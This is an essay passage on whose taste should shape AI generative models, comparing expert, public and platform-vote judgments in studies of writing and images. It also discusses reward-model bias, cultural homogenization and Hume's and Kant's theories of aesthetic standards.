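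A dislike of AI could also have affected the ratings. The trained raters correctly identified 94% of the authors as human or AI, and the non-experts identified 81%. In the poetry experiment, people who thought a poem was by AI rated its overall quality about 0.8 points lower than people who thought it was by a human.

### How trained writers changed their verdict

Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, used more experienced judges. They recruited 28 writers from leading American master's programs in creative writing and had them imitate 50 award-winning authors, including Margaret Atwood and Han Kang, in excerpts of up to 450 words. Three AI models received the same instructions and sample passages. The researchers also fine-tuned one of them, GPT-4o, separately on the complete works of each of 30 living authors.

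The 28 writers and 516 college-educated general readers then compared human and AI excerpts without knowing which was which. No writer judged their own work. The results are odds ratios, which divide the odds that a reader chose the AI excerpt by the odds that the reader chose the human one. If p is the share of choices that went to AI, then

odds ratio = [p/(1 − p)] / [(1 − p)/p] = [p/(1 − p)]²

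The square makes preferences look stronger than they are. An odds ratio of 8.16 means that readers chose AI 74% of the time, or just under three times as often as they chose the human excerpt. The table converts all the odds ratios into shares:

| Readers | Question | AI with instructions only | AI fine-tuned on the author |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained writers | Closer to the author's style? | 0.16 (29% chose AI) | 8.16 (74%) |
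| Trained writers | Better written? | 0.13 (27%) | 1.87 (58%) |
| General readers | Closer to the author's style? | 1.06 (51%) | 16.65 (80%) |
| General readers | Better written? | 1.82 (57%) | 5.42 (70%) |

Before fine-tuning, the two groups disagreed about which excerpts were better written. Afterward, both preferred the AI excerpts, though the writers' preference was modest and could plausibly be as low as 52%. The reversal is striking because the writers were choosing AI excerpts over work by members of their own group.

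The fine-tuned models seem to have lost habits that bothered the writers more than the general readers. An AI detector flagged 97% of the excerpts made with instructions only, but 3% of the fine-tuned ones. The writers were less likely to choose an instructions-only excerpt the more strongly the detector flagged it, and the effect was much weaker for general readers. Clichés explained about a sixth of the effect on the writers, so the writers must have noticed other things as well.

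This is encouraging for developers who worry that expert-chosen examples will put off everyone else. Prize juries and critics had singled out these authors, yet fine-tuning on their books made general readers like the output more. But the test used only one AI excerpt for each of 30 authors, so it can't show whether readers would tire of the style over a whole book.

The writers also agreed with one another more than the general readers did. For the excerpts made with instructions only, the published agreement statistics imply that two writers picked the same one as better written about 77% of the time, compared with 55% for two general readers. The public's preference for AI was therefore a small majority among readers who often disagreed. Chakrabarty and colleagues also cite a blind quiz by The New York Times in which 54% of more than 86,000 readers preferred AI passages.

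### Slow judges and quick voters

Surge AI, a data company that hires poets to compare AI outputs, argues that quick public votes reward the wrong qualities. It points out that visitors to LMArena, a site where anyone can vote between two AI answers, often spend only a few seconds on each pair. Confident prose and neat formatting make a strong first impression, but it takes longer to notice continuity errors, such as a character who sits down in a diner booth and later falls out of a chair.

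Surge AI's alternative is a leaderboard called *Hemingway-bench*, whose judges include professional screenwriters, poets, speechwriters and copyeditors. They compare two models' answers without knowing which model wrote which, and score each answer overall and on eight qualities, including coherence and humor. The tasks include bedtime stories, emails to landlords and imitations of 1950s Beat poetry. Surge AI reports more than 5,000 comparisons.

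In one of them, a judge rejected a story because its first five sentences contained four metaphors. The automated grader from EQ-Bench, another writing test, strongly preferred that story. Surge found that the grader's choices matched those of expert writers as little as 43% of the time, below the 50% expected by chance.

Surge sells training data and test environments, which it advertises at the top of the leaderboard, so it makes money when developers decide they need expert judgment. It also chose its judges partly by their scores on its own platform, which may favor writers who share the company's standards. That doesn't make their judgments wrong, but Surge gives no figures for how the public would judge the same answers.

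The comparison with LMArena also doesn't separate the effect of expertise from the effect of time, because Surge's judges are professional writers who also read more slowly than the voters it criticizes. A patient amateur would probably notice the missing chair too. Before paying for a professional panel, a developer could test this by giving some amateurs as much time as the experts get.

### When experts and the public agree

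Unlike the studies of writing, one study of images found that experts and the public preferred the same system. *PrefGen* (Mo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents an image generator that adapts to a user's taste. The researchers showed 15 people with experience in visual design a user's earlier preferences and asked which of two new images suited that user better. These experts chose PrefGen's image over each rival's more than 63% of the time. Fifty people recruited online made 900 comparisons and also favored PrefGen over all six rivals, choosing its images between 79% and 97% of the time. Mo and colleagues think people recruited online rely more on obvious cues such as color, which could explain the higher percentages.

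However, both groups judged whether an image matched someone else's taste. Two people can agree that a painting suits a user who likes muted greens even if one of them hates muted greens. The result shows that experts and the public can recognize the same match, but not that they like the same images.

Experts may also be poor at predicting what a particular person will choose. In another test by Mo and colleagues, ten experts saw several images that a real user had liked or disliked, then guessed which of two other images the user preferred. They were right 57.6% of the time, compared with 98.7% for simulated users, whose likes and dislikes came from fixed lists. Real people's choices are less consistent, so perhaps nobody could have predicted them much better.

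This matters because developers sometimes ask experts to think about other people. Jung, Garcinuno and Mateega (2025), in *UI-Bench*, asked 194 designers, web developers and other professionals which of two AI-made websites they would be more likely to deliver to a client. They chose this question to capture professional standards instead of personal taste. But a designer who loves unusual lettering might pick the tidier page because a client would probably accept it. That answer would combine the designer's standards with a guess about the client's. Jung and colleagues warn that expert taste matches lay users' taste only moderately well.

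### Stories that win on Reddit

An obvious advantage of platform votes is that millions of them already exist. *LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2026) uses upvotes from r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum where people write stories in response to short prompts. The dataset has 43,827 pairs of stories for training and 2,480 for testing, and the preferred story in each pair is the one with more upvotes.

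Reward models trained on these pairs picked the more popular story 78% of the time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best of the general AI models tested, did so 73% of the time without this training. A model can therefore predict much of what wins on the forum without training on its votes, though general models were probably already trained on plenty of Reddit text.

The researchers also read 50 pairs and found that winning stories often had a twist or a clever joke, such as a tyrant queen who wins over her opponents with absurd politeness. Similarly, Zhou and colleagues noticed when choosing examples for *LIMA* that witty Reddit replies often beat informative ones. A quiet story with no twist might do badly on the forum even if many readers would enjoy it in a magazine.

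A model trained on Reddit votes doesn't predict other judges' preferences well. Fein and colleagues used such a reward model to pick the best and worst AI-written stories for each of 40 prompts. When 46 people in the US and UK compared them, they chose the higher-rated story only 56.4% of the time. Fein and colleagues reasonably count this as evidence that the reward model works on new stories, but the effect is small for a comparison between the highest- and lowest-rated stories. On five other tests of writing preferences, the model scored 67% on one and between 47% and 54% on the rest. Those tests mostly used AI-written text and edited drafts, so the different material may partly explain the lower scores.

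### Early votes and the top of the page

People who vote on a website can usually see how others have voted. To measure how this affects ratings, Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013), in *Social Influence Bias*, ran an experiment on a news site that MIT News describes as similar to Reddit. Over five months, they randomly changed the ratings of 101,281 comments. A false upvote made further positive ratings 32% more likely and raised the final score by 25% on average. A false downvote had no lasting effect on the score, because other users tended to correct it.

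Two equally good comments can therefore end up with different scores because of one early vote. Sean Taylor (2013), in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*, calls this path dependence. According to Pacific Standard's *The Impressive Power of an Upvote on Reddit*, Maria Glenski and Tim Weninger used a program to upvote, downvote or ignore 93,019 new Reddit posts at random, and found that a single vote made a big difference to a post's score four days later.

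In 2006, Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts published the Music Lab experiment, in which people listened to unfamiliar songs and could download them. Some participants saw how often others had downloaded each song, and the rest chose independently. The researchers used the independent choices to measure each song's quality. *The difference between a herd and a crowd* reports that when people could see the download counts, the best songs never flopped and the worst never became big hits, but almost any other result was possible.

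Ranking adds another problem. Sites often put popular posts at the top, where more people read them, so a post can get more upvotes than one below it even when a smaller share of its readers upvote it. Suppose 600 people read the first story in a thread and 10% of them upvote it, while only 200 scroll down to the second and 15% of them upvote it. The first story gets 60 votes and the second gets 30.

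Fein and colleagues try to correct for this by using a pair of stories only if the more popular one was posted later, and so had less time to collect votes. The rule seems to help, since a small model trained without it reached only about 65% accuracy, even with about nine times as many pairs.

They also drop pairs in which the vote counts differ by less than a quarter of the higher count, which offers some protection against the influence of early votes. If an early upvote raised a story from 100 votes to 125, its lead over an equally good story with 100 would be only 20% of the higher count, so the pair would be dropped. But 25% is an average effect measured on news comments, and some stories may gain much more. Neither rule corrects for an author's existing fans, which Fein and colleagues also mention as an influence on votes.

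It's also unclear whose taste the votes represent. The voters are people who enjoy this kind of forum, read English, opened the thread and chose to vote. Reddit keeps individual votes private, and *LitBench* has no information about the voters' ages or countries. For the photography contest site behind AVA, researchers could at least find out where many of the most active reviewers lived.

### Choosing between them

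Each source has different biases, so the best choice depends on what a developer wants to know:

| Source | Likely biases | Most useful when |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | Shared training, and impatience with habits they have seen many times | Flaws take skill to notice, or users will see a lot of the model's work |
| General public | Easy, impressive work, especially when people judge quickly | The work is for a general audience |
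| Platform users | Early votes, position on the page and one community's sense of humor | The developer needs a huge number of judgments, or is making something for that community |

Parents and children are better judges than novelists of whether a child will enjoy a bedtime story, but a copyeditor is more likely to catch a contradiction in the plot. A developer could use platform votes to find thousands of promising stories cheaply, but should have other people compare a sample of them without seeing the votes.

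Better methods can also reduce some of these biases. Members of the public could read a dozen outputs from each model instead of one, so they might notice repeated phrases. A platform could show stories in random order and hide the scores until people have voted.

None of these studies had experts, the public and platform users judge the same works under the same conditions. A developer could do this on a small scale by asking some of a product's users to judge pairs of works that experts have already judged, first quickly and then with as much time as the experts had. If the users come to agree with the experts, the experts had probably noticed something that the users missed at first. If they still disagree after careful reading, the two groups probably want different things, and the developer can't settle which group to serve by collecting more data.

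## What is lost when one standard of taste is built in?

Suppose a developer designs an image model for people who like glossy posters. People who prefer photocopied flyers lose little if they can still get that look by asking for it. They lose more if the model adds gloss whatever they ask for, or if they see so much gloss that they come to expect it. Researchers have tested fairly directly whether image models follow unusual requests, but they know much less about whether the models change people's taste.

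### Asking for an unattractive picture

In *Position*, Guo, Qian and colleagues (2026) asked image models for deliberately unattractive pictures. They started with 300 captions from COCO, a collection of everyday photographs. They took descriptions of bad work on 12 dimensions, including lighting, color and detail, from the guidelines of VisionReward, a system for scoring images. An AI model then rewrote each caption as a request for a picture with two to four of these faults. One prompt was for a dark, fragmented, unfinished picture of a train.

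Each image model made one picture from the plain caption and another from the rewritten prompt. An AI judge then decided which picture fit the rewritten prompt better. The model succeeded if the judge chose the picture made from that prompt, even if it fit only slightly better.

| Family | Model | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Flux | Flux Dev (base model) | 56% |
| Flux | DanceFlux (tuned for aesthetics) | 36% |
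| Flux | PrefFlux (tuned on preferences) | 60% |
| Flux | Flux Krea (tuned to a particular taste) | 78% |
| SDXL | SDXL (base model) | 72% |
| SDXL | Playground (tuned for aesthetics) | 58% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | Base model | 71% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | Tuned to follow instructions | 72% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | Tuned with PickScore | 69% |
| Google | Nano Banana | 99% |

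DanceFlux did worst. In 64% of cases, asking it for an unattractive picture worked no better than giving it the plain caption. Playground also did clearly worse than its base model, but the small drop after tuning with PickScore could easily be due to chance.

The other two tuned models did better than Flux Dev, so training on preferences doesn't always make a model ignore odd requests. Krea's engineers built Flux Krea, the "opinionated" model, because they distrusted averaged taste. Guo and colleagues suggest that it did well because its developers started from a version with no preference training and tuned it only lightly. A model can evidently be built around a strong taste and still follow requests for something else.

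The failure rates depend on the measure used. BLIP, an older model that measures how well a picture matches a text, seems to have been a much easier test, with DanceFlux scoring 81% and Flux Dev 89%. But DanceFlux came last on both measures.

### When the right picture gets the lower score

Guo and colleagues also had reward models score both pictures against the rewritten prompt. They counted the AI judge's choice as correct and left out ties. PickScore gave the correct picture the higher score 85% of the time, ImageReward 76%, HPSv2.1 57% and HPSv3 only 38%. One prompt asked for poor lighting, no shadows and a lot of noise. HPSv3 gave 0.17 to the picture that had these faults and 11.56 to the clean one.

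BLIP and CLIP, which had no training on aesthetic preferences, were right 97% and 91% of the time, so the prompts weren't too hard to understand. HPSv3 learned mostly from pairs on which nearly all annotators agreed, so it had little chance to learn when someone might want a noisy picture. Guo and colleagues don't consider its scores a malfunction, since developers design these models to reward general appeal as well as fit with the prompt. But a generator trained on such scores will learn to ignore part of the request.

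HPSv3 also usually scored happy pictures higher when the prompt asked for anger, fear or sadness. The researchers had Nano Banana make pictures of happy people and then edit them to look angry, afraid or sad. HPSv3 gave the edited version the higher score only 19% of the time when the prompt asked for anger, 32% for fear and 44% for sadness. BLIP did so 79% to 96% of the time. The happy picture was always the original, so HPSv3's lower scores for the edited versions may partly reflect flaws that the editing introduced.

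DanceFlux had a similar weakness when it generated faces. On BLIP's measure of how well a picture shows the requested emotion, it scored 0.61 for happiness but only 0.27 for anger. Flux Dev scored about 0.5 for both.

### *The Scream* scores 5.23

The best-known example in the study is Edvard Munch's *The Scream*, which scored 5.23 on HPSv3, while polished AI images typically score between 10 and 15. Henri Matisse's *Luxe, Calme et Volupté* scored even lower, at 1.73, according to Guo and colleagues' conference poster.

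These scores may have little to do with Munch or Matisse in particular. The researchers also tested about 10,000 real artworks in many styles, and some reward models scored them well below AI-generated images, even those from some early generators. A low score could reflect a bias against paintings in general, perhaps because a photograph of an old canvas looks different from a digital image. To show that HPSv3 specifically penalizes rebellious art, someone would have to compare its scores for *The Scream* with its scores for conventional paintings.

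Guo and colleagues reply that the cause doesn't matter much for training. Current generators can imitate these styles, and a generator trained on the scores would get less reward for doing so. This seems right, but then the test shows a bias against the look of paintings more clearly than a bias against difficult art.

### Essays about Diwali and biryani

A built-in standard can also affect what people make themselves. For *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024) recruited 60 people in India and 58 in the United States. Everyone wrote four short texts in English, one each about a favorite food, public figure and festival, and one asking their boss for two weeks' leave. As they typed, just over half saw suggestions from OpenAI's GPT-4o that they could accept with one key.

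The researchers measured similarity by turning each text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and comparing the lists. The average similarity between Indian and American texts on the same topic was 0.48 without AI and 0.54 with it. The published statistical test overstates the certainty of this result because it treats 2,784 pairs of texts from 53 people as independent. Any shared helper would probably have increased similarity somewhat, since about half of each text written with AI came from the same model.

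AI moved the Indians' writing toward the Americans' more than the reverse. When only the Indians used AI, their texts moved 0.22 standard deviations closer to the Americans' unaided writing. When only the Americans used it, their texts moved 0.12 standard deviations closer to the Indians' unaided writing. But the Indians also relied on the suggestions more, for 53% of their text compared with 42%, which could explain part of the difference.

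Agarwal and colleagues then trained a simple classifier to tell which country a writer came from. Its accuracy fell from 90.6% to 83.5% when people used AI. For the emails alone, it fell from 82.9% to 60%, compared with about 55% for always guessing the larger group. The emails didn't mention festivals or food, so the classifier must have relied on subtler differences, which the AI suggestions had almost removed. Better grammar doesn't seem to explain this, because AI didn't reduce the Indians' errors more than the Americans'.

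The content also became more generic. One person who wrote about Diwali without AI described worshipping the goddess Laxmi and lighting earthen lamps. Someone who used AI wrote about family gatherings, joyous celebrations and warmth. An essay on biryani written without AI mentioned the Malabar style, lemon pickle and date chutney, while one written with it praised the dish's "rich flavors and spices".

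There is less evidence that people changed what they chose to write about. The model's first suggestion was always pizza or sushi for food and Christmas for a festival, but 13.9% of Indians chose Christmas with AI, compared with 12.5% without it. The share who chose an Indian public figure was 44% with AI and 54% without it, but the sample was so small that the difference could be chance.

GPT-4o could suggest Indian things once someone had typed enough Indian context, so its Western suggestions were a default. But people who use autocomplete inside an email program usually can't give the model instructions, and they see its default before they finish their own sentence. The study can't show whether the default came from chosen examples of good writing or from the mass of text that the model learned from first.

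### Does everyone's work start to look alike?

If many people accept the same default, their work can become more alike. *Design Theater* (Imteyaz, Imteyaz and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 writing experiment by Doshi and Hauser in which individual texts got better with AI, but the collection as a whole became less varied.

The evidence is weaker for web design. Imteyaz and colleagues gave 24 tasks to five AI tools, including ChatGPT, Claude and Vercel v0, and compared the 120 resulting interfaces. The average difference between any two tools ranged from 0.119 to 0.151 for overall appearance and from 0.181 to 0.211 for layout, but from 20.6 to 39.7 for color. The researchers conclude that the tools converge in appearance and layout.

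A narrow range in these figures means that every pair of tools differs by about the same amount. That amount could be large, so the figures don't show convergence. To show it, the researchers would need a comparison, such as interfaces that human designers made for the same tasks.

Websites were already becoming more alike before generative AI. Imteyaz and colleagues cite research by Goree and others that found layout differences fell by more than 30% after 2007, largely because developers shared libraries of ready-made parts such as Bootstrap. Shin, Lee and Gao say in *Interrogating Design Homogenization in Web Vibe Coding* (2026) that it remains unclear how much AI adds to this. *InteractWeb-Bench* (2026) describes design differences between models, such as GPT-4.1's tendency to use textured backgrounds, but this is based on looking at examples rather than on measurement.

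Images converge more clearly when nobody intervenes. Hintze, Proschinger Åström and Schossau (2025), in *Autonomous language-image generation loops converge to generic visual motifs*, had one model draw a picture and another describe it. The first model then drew a new picture from the description, and so on for 100 rounds. They did this 700 times with varied starting prompts, and the pictures ended up as one of 12 motifs the researchers call "visual elevator music", such as a stormy lighthouse or a palatial interior.

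This loop shows which subjects the models drift toward when details get lost, but it is a poor model of how people use image generators, because someone who wanted a bus station picture would stop when a lighthouse appeared. In Scimex's *Asked to generate diverse pictures, describe them, then reproduce them*, Hintze attributes the drift largely to the training images, whose common denominator is "what we take pictures of". The drift may therefore come more from what millions of people photograph than from anyone's choice of good examples.

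Work can also become more alike on the surface while the ideas behind it stay varied. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture* (2026) examined code from Kaggle, a website that hosts data science competitions. After ChatGPT's release, competitors quickly converged on 42 as their random seed, an arbitrary number that starts a program's random choices. AI tools seemed to standardize how people wrote and assembled their solutions without necessarily narrowing their strategies. This finding may not reassure designers, because Kaggle competitors share a goal and a score, while some designers might consider the surface the most important part of their work.

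### Does people's own taste change?

Guo and colleagues suggest that people may adapt to the models. In their account, a person who asks for a picture of decay or grief and gets a glossy one gradually learns to see gloss as good output. Glossy pictures also fill social media, audiences get used to them, and their preferences then help train the next model. The researchers propose this effect, which they call "reversed alignment", but don't measure it.

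Research on repeated viewing could support either side. *Aesthetic Processing Differences Between Representational and Defamiliarized Photographic Images* describes studies in which repetition made people like something more and others in which it made them like it less. The method may explain the difference, since liking tended to rise when people looked first and rated later, and to fall when they had to keep judging. Someone who scrolls past AI pictures might therefore come to like them, while an annotator who rates them all day might grow tired of them.

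Malecki and Appel (2025), in *The impact of exposure to generative AI art on aesthetic appreciation*, showed art to 470 people in the United States and told them that either an AI or a human had made it. People liked the art less if they thought it was by an AI. Seeing the art didn't significantly change their views on AI or on careers in art. But this was a single online study of a label's effect, so it can't show how seeing AI pictures for months would affect people.

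Longer use of AI has also shifted people's preferences about whom to confide in. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), people talked with an AI for 28 days, and the share who would rather discuss personal matters with an AI than with a human rose from 25.4% to 31.9%. There was no such rise among those who talked only about non-personal topics. Getting used to confiding in an AI is only weakly analogous to acquiring a taste for its pictures.

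A direct test would randomly assign people to use either a glossy image generator or a more varied one for several months. If the generators had changed their taste, the two groups would also choose differently among posters designed by people.

### What about the next *Olympia*?

Even if AI doesn't change anyone's taste, a fixed standard could exclude styles that people would have learned to admire. Li (2026) argues this in *We Built a Salon, We Called It Alignment*, a workshop paper named after the official art exhibition in Paris. Li thinks a reward model trained on Parisian taste in the 1860s would have scored *Olympia*, Édouard Manet's painting of a nude woman staring at the viewer, below the average academic painting. The model would have reflected the taste of its time correctly but misjudged the painting's place in history. On this view, training on current preferences suppresses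 the kind of work that starts new movements.

The outcome of the thought experiment depends on whose taste the model learned. The Salon's jury accepted *Olympia* in 1865, and most of the attacks on it came from critics and visitors. A model trained on the jury's decisions might have accepted the painting, while one trained on newspaper reviews would have rated it poorly.

Li also claims that every movement that overturned an entrenched style, such as Impressionism or Cubism, first met with rejection. This is almost true by definition, because we wouldn't say a movement had overturned the establishment if the establishment had welcomed it. Li accepts that patrons largely welcomed the Renaissance, so a major change in art doesn't have to begin with rejection.

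Early rejection can also look like a sign of greatness because people forget the rejected works that failed. Suppose critics reject 900 of 1,000 new works and welcome the other 100. A century later, nine of the rejected works and six of the welcomed ones are considered masterpieces. A historian writing only about these 15 masterpieces would correctly report that critics had rejected most of them, but would leave out the other 891 rejected works. Among all 1,000 works, 6% of the welcomed ones became masterpieces, compared with 1% of the rejected ones.

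These numbers are invented, and real ones would be hard to get because a researcher would need records of forgotten works as well as famous ones. But they show why a list of rejected geniuses isn't evidence that rejection predicts later worth.

Li's main worry still holds despite this objection. In the example, a developer who kept only the welcomed works would lose nine of the 15 masterpieces, even though the critics were usually right. Rewarding unpopular work wouldn't solve the problem, because almost all of it would resemble the 891 failures. Li instead proposes that a person give the model a constraint to work within, believing that styles arise in response to particular materials, technologies and ideas.

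Reward training could be harsher than an art jury in one respect. A painter rejected by a jury could still show the work elsewhere, but training makes a model less likely to produce such a picture at all. Styles that were once rebellious do eventually gain acceptance. Impressionist paintings, for instance, were among the highest scorers when Taylor and colleagues tested the LAION predictor on WikiArt. That doesn't help a style that is unpopular now, though people can still paint in it without a model.

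### Can users get around the standard?

Defenders of a strong default can point out that most people like what they get, but the two studies described here show only that AI pictures can please many people, not that one style can. Chen (2026), in *Beauty Is Human*, analyzed an online test in which 11,123 people tried to tell which of 50 pictures were by humans and also named a favorite. Of those most negative about AI art, 47% chose an AI picture as their favorite, compared with 60% of those most positive about it. Since 26 of the pictures were by AI, choosing at random would give 52%. *Human perception of art in the age of artificial intelligence* reports that people preferred AI images to similar human paintings when neither had a label.

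Guo and colleagues accept that a system may follow general preferences when the user hasn't asked for anything else, but they object to overriding an explicit request. Nano Banana's 99% suggests that developers don't have to choose between following such requests and making good conventional pictures, because the researchers found that it also makes excellent conventional ones. Its polished style is therefore only a default, at least for the faults they tested.

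DanceFlux comes much closer to being unable to make unattractive pictures on request. The researchers gave it pictures that Nano Banana had already made unattractive, along with the prompts asking for that look. DanceFlux still cleaned them up, raising their HPSv3 scores by an average of 3.13 points. Flux Krea raised the scores by 2.18 points but kept more of the requested faults. Such a limit may be reversible, since the researchers got some successful pictures from Flux Dev by adding a small set of newly trained weights. That helps people who can retrain an open model, but not people who use a closed one through a website.

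Reference images can override some parts of a style more easily than others. In *Back to Back with a Copy* (2026), researchers had Google's Gemini imitate works by contemporary artists who had agreed to take part. The imitations consistently matched the originals' textures and colors, but their composition varied widely. A user who supplies a favorite poster made from torn paper and two inks might therefore get the same texture and colors but a different layout.

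More guidance from people also helps. In *Stable diffusion models reveal a persisting human and AI gap* (2025), 255 people rated the creativity of pictures by artists, non-artists and an image generator. When the generator had more human guidance, its pictures were rated almost as creative as those of non-artists, but artists' pictures were still rated much higher. Developers could also adjust the default for each person. *AI Outperforms Humans in Personalized Image Aesthetics Assessment* (2026) describes a system that interviews people about their taste and predicts their ratings of images better than other people can.

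Changing one picture is easier than restoring variety across thousands of works. According to *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (2026), collections of AI-written texts add new content more slowly than collections of human writing, even when people change the prompts or settings to get more variety. In *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* (2026), paying people to be original made the wording of their AI-assisted stories more varied, but their structure and style were still more alike than in stories written without AI.

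One possible reason is that people can only ask a model to change what they notice. A writer can easily replace a cliché but may not realize, without reading other people's stories, that their own has the same shape. *Seeing the Hivemind* (2026) tested tools that steer users away from the answers AI models tend to agree on. Only one of 16 participants chose the standard system for creative projects, but the researchers had just explained the problem to them, which may have influenced their choice.

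## Does anyone's taste have a claim to be the standard?

When experts and the public prefer different posters, a developer needs a reason to give one group's taste more weight. The eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher David Hume made the best-known attempt to find such a reason. He thought that beauty exists only in the mind, but that some people still judge art better than others.

### Hume's true judges

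In his 1757 essay *Of the Standard of Taste*, Hume weighs two beliefs that seem to conflict. One is that if beauty is a feeling, nobody's feeling can be mistaken. The other is that calling the minor poet John Ogilby as good as Milton would seem as absurd as calling a molehill as high as a mountain.

Hume reconciles these beliefs by comparing taste with the senses. A person with a fever is a poor judge of flavors, although flavor too depends on the taster. Similarly, he thinks human minds are enough alike that certain qualities tend to please everyone, but many people are badly placed to notice them. A true judge has five marks:

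- strong sense, which lets a person see how the parts of a work fit together and serve its purpose
- delicacy, the ability to notice small or mixed qualities
- practice in judging that kind of art
- experience of comparing better and worse works
- freedom from prejudice, including friendship or rivalry with the artist

Hume's standard of taste is the joint verdict of people who have all five. He admits that they are rare.

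Hume explains delicacy with a story from *Don Quixote*. Two relatives of Sancho Panza taste wine from a barrel and call it good, but one notices a hint of leather and the other a hint of iron. People laugh at them until someone empties the barrel and finds an old key on a leather strap.

The key proves that the relatives noticed something real, but not that a trace of iron makes wine worse. *Not Circular* (Windsor, 2023) points out that the story leaves out this step. Similarly, a designer can use a ruler to prove that the letters on a poster are unevenly spaced, but can't use it to prove that even spacing looks better.

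### How to find a true judge

Hume asks how anyone could tell true judges from pretenders, and answers that this is a question of fact, which people can argue about like any other. Others have objected that his reasoning is circular. In the philosopher Peter Kivy's version of the objection, good works are those that good critics approve, good critics are people with the five marks, and people with the five marks are those who approve good works.

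Windsor argues that Hume escapes the circle because he has a separate way to identify good works, the test of time. Homer pleased readers in Athens and Rome two thousand years ago and still pleased readers in Paris and London in Hume's day. Prejudice or a powerful supporter can make a bad poet popular for a while, but that advantage should fade as the poems reach other countries and later generations. People can use the works that last to draw general rules about what pleases, and then use those rules to test critics.

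In Windsor's example, two people compare Caravaggio's paintings in the National Gallery in London. One points out that a disciple's hand in *The Supper at Emmaus* is too large for its position. If the other agrees that such errors are faults in this kind of painting but hadn't noticed this one, that is some evidence that the second person's taste is less delicate.

The test of time answers the charge of circularity, but it isn't very reliable. Caravaggio fell out of favor in the mid-1600s, and critics rediscovered him only in the early 1900s. Hume thought it absurd to consider John Bunyan the equal of Joseph Addison, yet Bunyan's *The Pilgrim's Progress* is now much better known than Addison's essays. A work also can't please later generations unless somebody preserves it, so the test partly measures who had the means to preserve things.

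The test is also too slow for much of what people ask AI models to make. Nobody knows yet which of last year's websites people will admire in a century. A recent prize, like those *DesignTaste* relied on, may reflect lasting quality or what Hume calls a "temporary vogue". A developer could avoid this problem by using only works that have lasted for centuries, but that would exclude all websites.

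Even if Hume had a reliable test, he would still have to explain why his five marks of a good judge are the right ones. He says everyone agrees they are valuable, but Windsor suggests exceptions. Certain dance music may sound best to people too drunk for strong sense, and the art critic Clement Greenberg avoided studying a painting at length before judging it. Judges may also need courage to champion works that others are prejudiced against. Different arts could therefore need different kinds of judges.

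### Where Hume says there is no standard

Hume thinks even true judges will disagree about some things. A reader's favorite author may be Ovid at twenty, Horace at forty and Tacitus at fifty, because a young person responds more to love poetry and an older one to reflection. Some people like simplicity and others ornament. He calls such preferences "innocent and unavoidable" and says no standard can decide between them. He also thinks people naturally enjoy characters and customs like their own. But he considers it a mistake for a critic to approve of only one style.

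This greatly limits what a developer can take from Hume. He gives experts no special authority over many of the choices a model makes for a user, such as whether a poster is plain or ornate. His argument better supports their authority on whether a poster's parts fit together or its lettering has faults most people would miss.

Age is one innocent difference in taste that a panel can hide. According to Guo and colleagues, about 89% of the annotators for HPSv3, the reward model trained on near-unanimous choices, were between 18 and 40. Even if all were true judges, they would probably represent Hume's younger readers, who prefer Ovid, better than his older readers, who prefer Tacitus.

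Hume also requires critics to judge a work from the point of view of its intended audience. A critic judging a speech given to a foreign crowd, for example, has to consider what that crowd believed and cared about. By this rule, an expert who judges a poster for teenagers should ask how teenagers would respond to it. This takes a different skill from noticing uneven letters, and the *PrefGen* tests suggest that experts may not have it.

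### Why care what true judges like?

In 2002, the philosopher Jerrold Levinson argued that the real problem for Hume is explaining why true judges' preferences should matter to anyone else. Suppose true judges exist, and all of them prefer sparse typography. Someone who loves glossy gradients might agree that the judges notice more and still ask why she should care what they prefer.

Levinson's answer appeals to that person's own interests. Works that have pleased people for centuries probably offer unusually rewarding experiences. People who can fully appreciate those works have shown that they can find such rewards, so their other recommendations are probably worth trying. The gradient lover might come to enjoy sparse posters more than gradients.

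This is a good reason to take a critic's advice about a novel or a symphony. It gets some support from the finding that general readers liked AI writing more after the models were fine-tuned on award-winning authors. But learning to enjoy something can take years, and a person whose temperament differs from the critic's may never enjoy it. People may also value having a taste of their own, which they would lose if everyone followed the same critics perfectly.

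The argument is even weaker as a reason to make expert taste a model's default, because someone who needs a flyer for a lost cat isn't trying to acquire a new taste. It does give people a reason to explore what experts like, and a model could help by suggesting a sparse version of a design alongside the glossy one.

### Kant and the survey

The German philosopher Immanuel Kant gave a different account in his *Critique of Judgment* (1790). People who call a wine agreeable mean that they like it themselves, but those who call something beautiful demand that everyone agree. They can't prove they are right by citing a rule, and they don't base the demand on past agreement. Kant thought the demand could still be legitimate, because pleasure in beauty comes from the free play of mental powers that everyone shares, rather than from personal interests.

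Kant's account explains why a disagreement about beauty can feel more serious than one about wine. But it doesn't tell a developer whom to follow, because two people who disagree can each demand that the other agree. It's Her Factory's *Aesthetic Taste in the AI era* adds that the "everyone" whose agreement mattered traditionally left out women, people of color and the working class. That is an objection to how people have used the idea, and a defender of Kant could reply that "everyone" should have included them.

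In *De Pulchritudine non est Disputandum?* (2019), Cova, Olivola and colleagues tested whether ordinary people think one person can be right about beauty and another wrong. They asked 2,392 people in 19 countries to describe something they found very beautiful and to imagine meeting someone who didn't find it beautiful at all. Only 7% said that one of the two was correct and the other wasn't, while 41% said both were correct and 52% said it makes no sense to talk about correctness here.

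The 7% was an average of figures ranging from 4.8% in Europe to 22% among 200 students in India and Indonesia, but the answer was the least popular in every region. More educated people were less likely to choose it, so a lack of education doesn't seem to explain why so few did.

The wording may have encouraged people to treat the disagreement as a report of two feelings. Cova and colleagues therefore ran two smaller follow-ups online, including one with a factual question for comparison:

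| What the two people disagree about | Said one was correct and the other wasn't |
|---|---|
| Something the respondent finds beautiful (main survey) | 7% |
| "I find this painting very beautiful" | 13% |
| "This painting is beautiful" | 23.3% |
| "I think that this tower is round" | 70.2% |

Almost everyone should have given that answer about the tower, so some people probably misunderstood the question. If 30% of those who believe in a right answer about paintings misunderstood it too, the true figure for the direct statement would be 23.3/70.2, or about 33%, which is still a minority, though a large one.

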